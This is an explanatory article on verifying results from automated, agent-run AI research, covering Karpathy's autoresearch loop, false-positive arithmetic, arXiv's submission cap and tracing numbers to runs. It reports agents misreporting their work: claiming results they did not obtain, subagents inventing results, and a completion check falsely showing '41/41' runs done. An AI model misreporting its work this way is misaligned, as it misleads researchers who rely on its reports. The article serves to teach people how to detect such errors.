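# Sanity checks and controlled comparisons in fast, automated research

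## How automated research works and where it can go wrong

Automated research is experimental work in which AI systems do most of what a human researcher used to do: propose a change, write the code for it, run the experiment, score it and write up the outcome. An AI system that plans and carries out a task over many steps like this is called an agent. Much of the work so far is research on AI itself, because those experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. A researcher can start an agent in the evening and find several dozen finished experiments in the morning. Nobody watched those experiments, and the person who reads the summary often has little other information about them.

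Some of what such summaries contain is wrong, and the errors are seldom visible in the text. Scientists used two kinds of checks for this problem long before AI. A sanity check is a quick test of whether a result, or the process behind it, makes sense at all. A controlled comparison tests two methods while keeping everything else the same. There are now more results that need these checks for each hour of human attention.

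### One research loop, step by step

A research loop is a cycle of proposing a change, running it, scoring it, and keeping or discarding it. A small, well-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Its task is to improve the training of a small language model, a program that learns to predict text.

Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes the system's three files. The agent may not change prepare.py, which prepares the data and contains the evaluator, the code that scores a trained model. It may change anything in train.py, about 630 lines of Python containing the model, the training loop and the optimizer, which adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) during training. The human writes program.md, a page of plain English instructions on what the agent should attempt, what it should leave alone, and when it should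 stop and report.

In each turn of the loop, the agent reads its instructions and the current training code, picks a change and edits train.py. Training then runs for five minutes of wall-clock time, not counting startup and compilation, and the evaluator scores the trained model. If the score beats the best one so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next turn. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else. A run is one execution of the training code with a fixed code version, settings, data and seed.

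The number by which a loop scores its runs is the metric. Autoresearch uses validation bits per byte. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually came next had probability *p*, the prediction costs −log₂ *p* bits: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth. The evaluator adds up these costs over a stretch of text and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

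bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ *p* over all tokens) ÷ (number of bytes)

Fewer bits per byte is better. Dividing by bytes matters because models can split the same text into tokens of different sizes. Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and uses 4 bits for each, while another splits them into 200 longer tokens and uses 4.8 bits for each. The second model looks worse per token, but it is better because it uses 960 bits for the whole text (0.96 per byte) and the first uses 1,000 (1.00 per byte).

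"Validation" refers to the text on which the evaluator computes the score. The model never trains on it, because a model can do well on text it has already seen by memorizing it. Held-out data is kept out of both training and tuning and used only to judge the result. The validation text in autoresearch is kept out of training but not out of tuning, because the loop uses the score on it after every run to decide which changes to keep.

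A score of 0.98 means little without a baseline, the existing method or settings against which a researcher judges a change. In autoresearch, the baseline starts as Karpathy's own version of train.py, which is already strong. Each time the agent keeps a change, the improved file becomes the new baseline.

Each training run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, most obviously the starting values of the model's weights. Running the program again with the same seed repeats those choices. Changing only the seed changes the score slightly, perhaps from 0.998 to 0.996.

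### The first results

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported the result that made the system famous. In two days, Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger, though still fairly small, language model, and its training time fell by 11%.

Most of the changes were adjustments that a patient engineer would make. On Karpathy's chart of an earlier session, which Garry's List reproduces, the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. It halved the batch (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its weights) from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which fitted more adjustments into the five minutes. It also added a short warm-up at the start of training, lengthened the slowdown at the end, and raised some of the learning rates, which set how large each adjustment is. The chart marks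 kept changes with green dots and discarded ones with gray. A green dot means that one run scored lower than the best run before it, and a gray dot means that one run did not. The chart therefore cannot support the claim in Garry's List that "Every green dot helped. Every gray dot was correctly discarded."

The 11% improvement is better evidence than any result from inside the loop, because the larger model played no part in the search and Karpathy judged it by a different measure, training time. But it is evidence only for the 20 changes together. A few of them could have had no effect or done slight harm, and the combined result would still have been an improvement.

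Others quickly tried the method. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch on a model trained on internal company data and reported 37 experiments overnight and a 19% gain in performance. Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because in autoresearch a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet. Kahn similarly says that AutoML systems tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose what to try, while an agent can read papers and form hypotheses.

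A program that picks settings from a fixed list can run only those settings, so its owner knows roughly what each experiment was. An agent that can write any code may instead run something nobody foresaw, and then describe it in its own words.

Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to work this way, with many agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to larger ones. He says the approach should extend to any metric "that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

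### How common such work has become

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own use of agents. It released *Research acceleration* (2026) on September 6 and a second report with the same main title on November 18. The October figures below come from the second report, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
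|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Success on delegated tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on delegated tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

An agent workday is eight hours of agent running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, summed across agents running in parallel. This figure measures activity, so three agents that spend eight hours each on a mistake count as three workdays. Before June, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By October, the daily peak for more than two thirds of the researchers averaged at least four agents at once, and four parallel streams of results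 are hard for one person to follow closely.

Researchers at OpenAI also run more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. However, OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a good deal over the same period, which would raise the number with or without agents.

The 46% success rate refers to tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. For the September report, OpenAI used another AI system to classify tasks as successes or failures and excluded those whose outcome stayed uncertain. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Results also varied widely by type of task. *OpenAI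 claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, at the extremes, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A completion rate also doesn't measure how many failures looked like successes, which matters more to someone reading an agent's report.

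In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", slang for machine output that looks finished but is worth little. They said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic also automates part of its research and development. The company estimated that the share led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. The index behind this estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It counts Claude as leading a task when Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision.

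On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, and readers can inspect the steps of any proof, whereas a sentence reporting an experimental score does not show how the score was obtained.

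### Five questions about one number

Suppose that an agent runs overnight on a system like autoresearch and reports that a new optimizer scores 2% better than the old one, at 0.980 bits per byte instead of 1.000. This example is made up, but agents report hundreds of results like it. Such a result can be wrong in at least five ways, and ruling out four of them does not rule out the fifth.

The sentence implies that a run with the new optimizer took place and ended at 0.980. That may be true, but the agent may also have misspelled the name of a setting, so that the program fell back on the old optimizer without warning. The run may have crashed, and the agent may have copied the figure from an earlier log. Or the agent may have found the method too hard to implement and written something simpler under the same name. Agents do sometimes report work they have not done. Checking whether the method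 was really run means tracing the number in the report to a particular execution of particular code.

A run can be exactly what the report describes and still produce nonsense, so a reader also has to ask whether the number is plausible, for example whether a model of this size could reach 0.980 in five minutes. A model that knew nothing and gave each of the 256 possible bytes an equal chance would score exactly 8, so a trained model that scores above 8 probably has a fault somewhere. A score close to zero should worry the reader more, since ordinary text is not that predictable and the most likely explanation is that the training data included some of the validation text. Rough arithmetic can also test published claims without opening any files. Seven hundred five-minute runs, one after another, would take a little over 58 hours, which is more than the 48 hours in two days. The gap may have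 an ordinary explanation, such as a rounded figure, runs that crashed early, or several runs at once, and it does not affect the 11%.

The 2% gain also depends on the 1.000, and the agent may have worked much harder on one method than on the other. If it tried thirty learning rates with the new optimizer and left the old one at its default, the gap could come from the tuning. Researchers call each side of a comparison an arm, and the two arms here should differ only in the optimizer. The five-minute limit in autoresearch helps by equalizing training time, but it doesn't equalize the number of attempts each arm receives. It also favors whatever learns fastest in five minutes. The smaller batch won because it allowed more steps in that time, and it might not help in a training run of several weeks.

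Both scores may also come from single runs. A difference of 0.02 is large if the old optimizer, rerun with only the seed changed, always scores between 0.999 and 1.001, but it is almost no evidence of improvement if those scores range from 0.97 to 1.03. The agent's sentence doesn't include this range. Longer searches make the result more doubtful, because an agent that tries many changes and reports the best one will tend to report a lucky run. Autoresearch, for example, once kept a change of seed as an improvement.

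Even a real, fair and repeatable gain may be a gain in the wrong thing. Karpathy wanted better ways to train larger models, and he used the five-minute score, measured in bits per byte on one particular stretch of text, as a proxy because it was quick to obtain. An agent can lower that score in ways that don't help train larger models, and a loop that tests hundreds of changes on the same validation text can accumulate ones that help only on that text. Readers should therefore check whether the score still measures progress towards the goal after so much use, and whether the 2% gain would also appear on text or a model not used in the search.

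## Does faster research produce less reliable results?

Every fault in the optimizer example could occur in a laboratory that runs one experiment a month. The argument that speed makes such faults more common assumes that experiments now take little effort, that the effort of careful checking has not fallen at the same rate, that errors favoring a new method are more likely to survive than errors against it, and that later work builds on whatever survives. If all four assumptions hold, a field that speeds up its experiments should accumulate wrong results, most of them in favor of new methods.

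Faster research can easily produce more wrong results, but that doesn't necessarily mean a larger share of results are wrong. A reader needs to know that share to decide how much to trust any single result.

### Testing the premises

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that the resources needed for one more data analysis are approaching zero. In a demonstration, they gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The agents could decide whom to include, what to adjust for and how to construct the depression score, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices. The first agent found a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D,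 with a p-value of 0.0006 (if there were no link, chance would produce a result at least this strong about six times in 10,000). The second found an effect of almost exactly zero, with a p-value of 0.855.

The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The agent that found no effect gave its figures per 1 nmol/L. Per 10 nmol/L, its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit its data reasonably well, runs from a drop of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060. That range includes the other agent's estimate. The agent that found no effect had chosen an analysis too imprecise to detect a small one, so its result doesn't show that no effect exists.

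Whether checking results still takes a lot of work depends on the field. In software, as Fa and Culjak point out, an agent can immediately run each new program against tests that bad programs will fail. In biology, only a new experiment can rule out an explanation, and more analysis of the same data mostly adds explanations. AI research falls in between. Its experiments are programs that are easy to rerun, but no test suite can establish whether a comparison was fair. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds a similar gap within statistics. Agents now routinely compute p-values but mostly omit the steps that give a p-value its meaning: working out whether the experiment is large enough, naming the main comparison in advance, and disclosing every test they tried.

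Expert judgment is the slowest check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to grade research that agents had done, but they could study only two papers because each review took days of an expert's time. Automated checkers are getting cheaper, so checking may not stay this slow for long.

Favorable errors survive partly because research loops select for better scores. Suppose that 100 runs in a loop like autoresearch contain a bug, and that half of the bugs improve the score while the other half worsen it. The loop discards the 50 runs with worse scores along with its other failed ideas, but may keep many of the 50 with better scores. Every bug that survives therefore makes a change look good. People select in a similar way when they search for the bug behind a disappointing number but write up a pleasing one without the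 same scrutiny. The vitamin D agents don't prove that agents favor pleasing results on their own, since Fa and Culjak told them what to find.

Autoresearch turns every kept change into the new baseline, so later results depend on earlier ones. If a project rests on 20 results and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A lucky score can also make the loop reject real improvements, because later changes have to beat it. Suppose the current settings really score 0.990 bits per byte, but one lucky run recorded 0.985. A later change with a real gain of 0.003 will typically score 0.987, and the loop will discard it.

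Dependence on earlier work also helps expose errors, because people who build on a method that does not work will tend to get disappointing results, and some of them will find out why. Many errors are also harmless, as a few useless changes among Karpathy's 20 would have been.

### The share of positive results that are false

The usual way to calculate how many positive results are false comes from *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), a paper on medical research. Here, a positive result means the test indicated that an idea helps. The share that are false depends on three numbers: *p*, the share of ideas that really help; the test's power, or its chance of detecting an idea that helps; and α, its chance of passing an idea that doesn't.

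false share = α(1 − *p*) ÷ [α(1 − *p*) + power × *p*]

If researchers try 1,000 ideas and 5% of them help, a test with a power of 80% detects 40 of the 50 good ones. If the test also passes 5% of the 950 useless ones, it adds about 48 false positives. More than half of the 88 positive results are then false, even though the test correctly rejects 95% of the useless ideas. If only 1% of the ideas help, the test detects 8 of the 10 good ones and passes about 50 of the 990 useless ones.

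| Case | Good ideas that pass | Useless ideas that pass | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ideas, 5% help | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| 10,000 ideas, 5% help | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 1,000 ideas, 1% help | 8 | 50 | 86% |
| 1,000 ideas, 5% help, power only 40% | 20 | 48 | 70% |
| 1,000 ideas, 5% help, 10% of useless ideas pass | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 1,000 ideas, 5% help, five attempts at each, best one reported | 50 | 215 | 81% |

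Running ten times as many experiments produces ten times as many false results but also ten times as many true ones, so speed alone does not change the share of results that are false. That share grows only if the ideas get worse, the checks become less thorough, or researchers report selectively.

Speed can cause all three, however. A researcher whose experiments took a month had good reason to test only promising ideas, but when an experiment takes five minutes, an idea with a 1% chance of working is worth trying. Ioannidis gives an extreme case, a search through 100,000 gene variants of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With a power of 60% and the usual 5% significance threshold, a variant that barely passes has roughly a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of about 700 changes, so even if all 20 were real improvements, fewer than 3% of its ideas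 helped enough to pass.

The last row of the table shows selective reporting. A useless idea has a 5% chance of passing in one attempt, but a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Ioannidis derived this for several teams that study the same question, where only the team with a positive result attracts attention. One agent can produce the same effect overnight by running five seeds and reporting only the one that passes. Ioannidis also modeled bias as the share *u* of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive. If *u* is 10% in the starting case, the share of positive results that are false rises from 54% to 77%. His 2005 paper named artificial intelligence among the fields where "only 'best' results are reported".

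Statisticians have criticized how Ioannidis used the formula more than the formula itself. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but said his proof that most are false was partly circular, because his model allows even good studies to provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any threshold and that the credibility of his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, which is a problem for AI experiments. A slightly different learning rate nearly always has some effect, so a researcher has to decide how large a gain counts as an improvement before *p* means anything.

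The 5% and 1% are illustrations, and measured figures are scarce. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* cites a test of Kosmos, an AI system that produces scientific reports, in which scientists judged 79.4% of 102 statements from three reports to be supported. That leaves about one in five unsupported, far fewer than 54%. But a statement in a report isn't necessarily a positive test result, and three reports are a small sample.

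### When output outgrows checking

Checks can also get thinner because nobody has time for them. Suppose that one person can check 20 results a week, catches every error in them, and works with agents that get one result in ten wrong. At 20 results a week, no errors get through. At 100, the person still checks 20 and removes two errors, and eight of the remaining 98 results are wrong. At 400, it is 38 of 398. For an output of *N*, a checking capacity of *C* and an error rate of *e*, the wrong share among accepted results is

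wrong share = *e*(*N* − *C*) ÷ (*N* − *eC*)

This share rises towards *e* but never exceeds it. Losing checks therefore does little harm when most unchecked results are right, but serious harm when half of them are false. The ratio of output to checking can change quickly. At OpenAI, agent workdays per human workday nearly doubled in about two months.

A laboratory can instead accept only results it has checked, but then it can work only as fast as it can check. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that research as a whole gains little from even a hundredfold speedup of some steps if the others stay slow. If a project takes nine days of experiments and one day of checking, making the experiments a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten days to 1.09. Skipping the check would then save 92% of the project's time, up from 10%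 before the speedup.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that arXiv, the largest website where researchers post papers before peer review, would limit each person to two submissions per calendar month from October 1, with no more than three active at once. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

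Volunteers screen these papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles.

The cap has not reduced the total so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. One possible explanation is that most submissions come from people who submit one or two papers, since the cap limits each author rather than the total.

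These figures are good evidence that output has outgrown a fixed capacity to screen it, but they are little help in estimating how many of the papers are wrong. arXiv's moderators judge whether a submission meets scholarly standards without rerunning its experiments. A thin paper can be correct, a study split into four articles has the same errors it would have as one, and some of the growth is more research. Avasthi (2026), who objects to the cap, argues that it ties the amount of science on record to the moderators' time, when people working with agents can now get from a question to a result in days. To show that quality had fallen, someone would have to sample papers from 2024 and 2026 and compare how many fail to replicate.

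arXiv does have one rule aimed at errors themselves. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. Even there, a count of submissions gives no idea how many papers break the rule.

### Speed also makes replication cheap

The same agents that produce doubtful results can test them again. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication greatly raises the chance that a positive finding is true. In the starting case, 88 of 1,000 ideas passed. If a researcher tests those 88 again with fresh runs, about 32 of the 40 good ideas pass again, but only two or three of the 48 useless ones do. The share of passing ideas that are useless drops from 54% to 7%. Retesting takes 88 extra tests, less than a tenth of the number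 in the original search, and loses eight good ideas.

When only 1% of ideas help, 86% of positive results are false after the first round of testing, 28% after a second and about 2% after a third. A wide search through poor ideas can therefore be sensible if the researcher treats the first positives as candidates and runs the later rounds.

These numbers are based on the assumption that errors are independent across tests. That is roughly true of errors due to chance, but not of those caused by a bug, a badly tuned baseline or validation text that has leaked into the training data. Those faults recur in every rerun, so the result looks more reliable each time.

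Fa and Culjak want agents to try to refute analyses, which is harder than repeating them. They argue that if an analysis takes almost no effort, so does an attempt to refute it, and authors who use agents have little excuse for not trying. They point to POPPER, a system in which agents design a sequence of tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong. In expert comparisons, it performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. It works only with existing databases, so it cannot run a new experiment to distinguish between two explanations.

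### Pace or judgment

The problem may be poor judgment rather than speed, which would make an agent's research poor at any pace. Kirgis and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for this view. They invented a test called a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same problem.

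The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors, the open web and several AI reviewing tools. The six days include a 24-hour extension, which the team granted after the agents handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer still rated a weak reject.

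The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and read the literature competently. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals for the alarm, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewing author called "a huge leap". The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and the built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never backtracked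 to start afresh.

The agents also used their resources poorly. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It used just over a third of its model budget, and the other agent used about 40%. Finally, both agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review available to it.

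The agents left so much time unused that more would probably not have helped. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) saw something similar with older models in *ResearchGym*. The team removed the methods that published papers had proposed and asked an agent to improve on the papers' baselines. It succeeded in one of 15 runs, and its performance leveled off after about nine hours. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, observed in June that Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

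Still, pace and judgment are hard to separate here. An agent that cuts 42 hours of exploration to five is rushing, whatever the reason. Small tests also have low power, which raises the share of false positives in the formula. At a power of 20%, only 10 of the 50 good ideas pass, along with 48 useless ones, so 83% of the positives are false. The other 40 good ideas are wrongly rejected. The agents in the shadow evaluations erred mainly in this direction, by abandoning ideas too early.

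Cong Lu, who co-created the AI Scientist, an earlier system for automating research from idea to paper, had a different explanation. In a *Nature* news story, republished in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Lu said the agents had too few guardrails. He said a more restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, would easily fix some of the problems. Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's leaders, replied that the team had tried to give the AI a fair chance and was still improving the scaffold and testing better models.

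Lu is probably right about some of the failures. A program can enforce a page limit and keep an agent from stopping early. But Kirgis and colleagues tried preventing early stops when they repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's Codex software. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, the program sent it back to work with a fresh review. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but its tests were again too small and its paper again lacked a new contribution. It did find a dataset with real changes over time, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes.

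Two questions and a handful of runs are too few for a firm conclusion. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. Some members of the core team also disclose that they were known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Models have improved since. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought full automation of AI research unlikely. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

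The shadow evaluations are also evidence against the premise that favorable errors survive. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to cherry-pick results or keep analyzing until something looked significant. In the logs, the agents instead started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had explicit instructions to double-check their work, caught each error before it reached the final draft.

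## Confirming that the reported process was the one run

An agent sometimes reports a different process from the one the computer ran. A subagent that invents a result is an extreme case. To catch such mismatches, a reader can check whether the code, settings, data, model, seed and environment that produced a number match those named in the report. The environment is everything around the program that can affect its output, such as the software libraries and the type of processor.

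A result can fail this check and still be reproducible, meaning that the same process gives the same number again. Suppose the agent in the optimizer example misspelled a setting, so the old optimizer ran, and the score improved to 0.980 because the agent had also changed the batch size. Anyone who reruns the program will get 0.980, but the report attributes that score to the new optimizer, which never ran. Conversely, an agent can describe its run accurately and still get a slightly different number when it reruns the program.

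A process that was run exactly as reported is correct only if it also answers the question. An agent that trained on leaked validation text may have run exactly what it described, but its score still doesn't answer the question.

### Faults that produce no error message

The faults that matter most here let the program finish and print a plausible score, so they are easier to miss than a crash.

Many training programs use a default for any setting they don't recognize, so a misspelled setting causes no error. The settings file still names the new method, and the agent may later quote it as proof that the method ran.

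An experiment that calls a language model over the internet has a similar weakness. The software may switch to another model when the requested one is unavailable, and the same name may not always refer to the same model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing tool that therefore logs both the model requested and the model the provider reports. The provider's report can also be incomplete. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that researchers have detected switches to cheaper or less precise versions of a model by comparing its outputs over time.

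Programs save results to avoid repeating work. If the label on a saved result leaves out the setting that changed, the program returns the old result for the new method. An agent may also have written code that fills gaps in a table with zero or the last good score. When a run crashes, this placeholder then appears in the chart as if it were a measurement.

Perhaps the hardest fault to notice is a new function that nothing calls. The agent writes the function correctly and tests it alone, but never connects it to the training program. Anyone who reads the code will find the new method, even though training runs without it.

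A change made in training can be lost before the model is tested. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) describes this in language models whose weights take only three values. Converting such a model to a common 16-bit format for export can undo most of the changes made by training at a low learning rate. A score measured on the exported file is then the score of a model close to the one from before that training.

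### Tracing a number back to its run

The check starts with a run record, which saves the run's code version, settings, data, seed, environment, logs and outputs. Hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files' contents, make the record hard to confuse with another. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. Anyone who has the hash of the training data can later confirm that their copy is the same.

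*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives a fairly complete example. Its agent keeps records that it can add to but not overwrite, and commits each plan before running the experiments that use it. The records include every call to a language model with its request, response and cost, a description of the environment, a list of SHA-256 hashes, and each claim with its evidence. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), each trial has identifiers that link the proposal, the code change, the run, the score and the decision to keep or discard the change.

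A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was archived, but a run could still have used a different file. This limit applies to *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026), where all 34 source files behind a set of experimental records matched their archived hashes. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* makes the same point about provenance (the traceable link from a reported number to the run that produced it), noting that a detailed record may still describe a process other than the one that ran.

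An account that the agent could edit would be weak evidence about the agent, so it matters who writes the record. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the free research assistant made by their company, which logs the agent's actions by observing them and gives the agent no tool for writing to the log. The log does not yet capture the software environment, so the user still depends on files the agent writes for that information. This is a serious gap. The paper cites a 2024 study by Samuel and Mietchen of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code with its results) whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 gave the original result. Missing or unusable software libraries were the largest single cause of failure.

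The next step is to compare the record directly with the plan. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Fable 5 that planned to test four families of functions at two settings each. Its launcher, the script that starts the runs, included only one setting for each of these families. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on that count in later reviews.

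A researcher also needs positive evidence that the changed code ran, because none of the faults above produces an error message.

| Possible fault | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Setting ignored | The name and settings of the optimizer, printed from inside the running program |
| Model substituted | The model name returned with each response |
| Old result reused | A log for this run with new start and end times, or a rerun with saved results deleted |
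| Placeholder after a crash | A training log that continues to the last step, and a normal exit |
| New function never called | A counter inside the function that rises during training |

A quick way to test for an unused function is to put a deliberate error in it. If training still finishes, nothing called the function. Another way is to run the program with and without the change, using the same seed. If the scores are identical to the last digit, the change probably had no effect. Different scores are weaker evidence that it had one, because an unchanged program can sometimes give different scores even with the same seed.

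Replaying the baseline means running it again from its own record to see whether it returns its old score. If it doesn't, something may have changed since the first run, perhaps a library, the data or the evaluator, and the old score is no longer safe to compare with new ones. In a loop like autoresearch, this costs one five-minute run out of several hundred. A successful replay is evidence only about the baseline and the shared equipment; whether the new optimizer ran is still open. (Running the baseline against itself can also test a comparison, which is a different use.)

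Finally, someone has to trace every number in the report to an entry in a result file, and that entry to a run. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a single command regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures from saved results, without any AI calls. Producing those results again is harder, because the models don't always give the same output twice.

### Why identical settings can give different outputs

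Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. Setting a value called the temperature to zero makes the program always pick the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt should then always get the same answer.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

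The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A graphics processor (GPU) adds up thousands of products to compute each token, and it may divide that work differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change one person's answer even though the model doesn't use their text to produce it. Usually the effect is too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same probability, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer follows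 from that choice.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had blamed a different mechanism, in which parallel parts of the processor finish in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for the calculations that produce a model's answers. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. Finishing order can matter in training, where one common routine adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

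When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since built the method into their software, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown there of about 34%.

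*BlockLock* (2026) found a cause other than batch size. Outputs differed even when a single request ran alone with a fixed seed, because the software sometimes chose a different routine for one of the calculations. Disabling that routine made the repeated runs identical. A seed can't prevent such differences because it fixes the random choices but not the rounding.

How closely a replay should agree with the original depends on what it repeats. Recomputing a score from saved outputs involves no language model, so it should normally match to the last digit. A rerun on the same machine with deterministic routines should match too. Autoresearch runs may not match even with such routines, because training stops after five minutes and a slightly slower machine completes fewer steps. *Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents, treats each rerun of a model on someone else's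 server as a new random experiment and keeps exact checks for calculations made from saved data.

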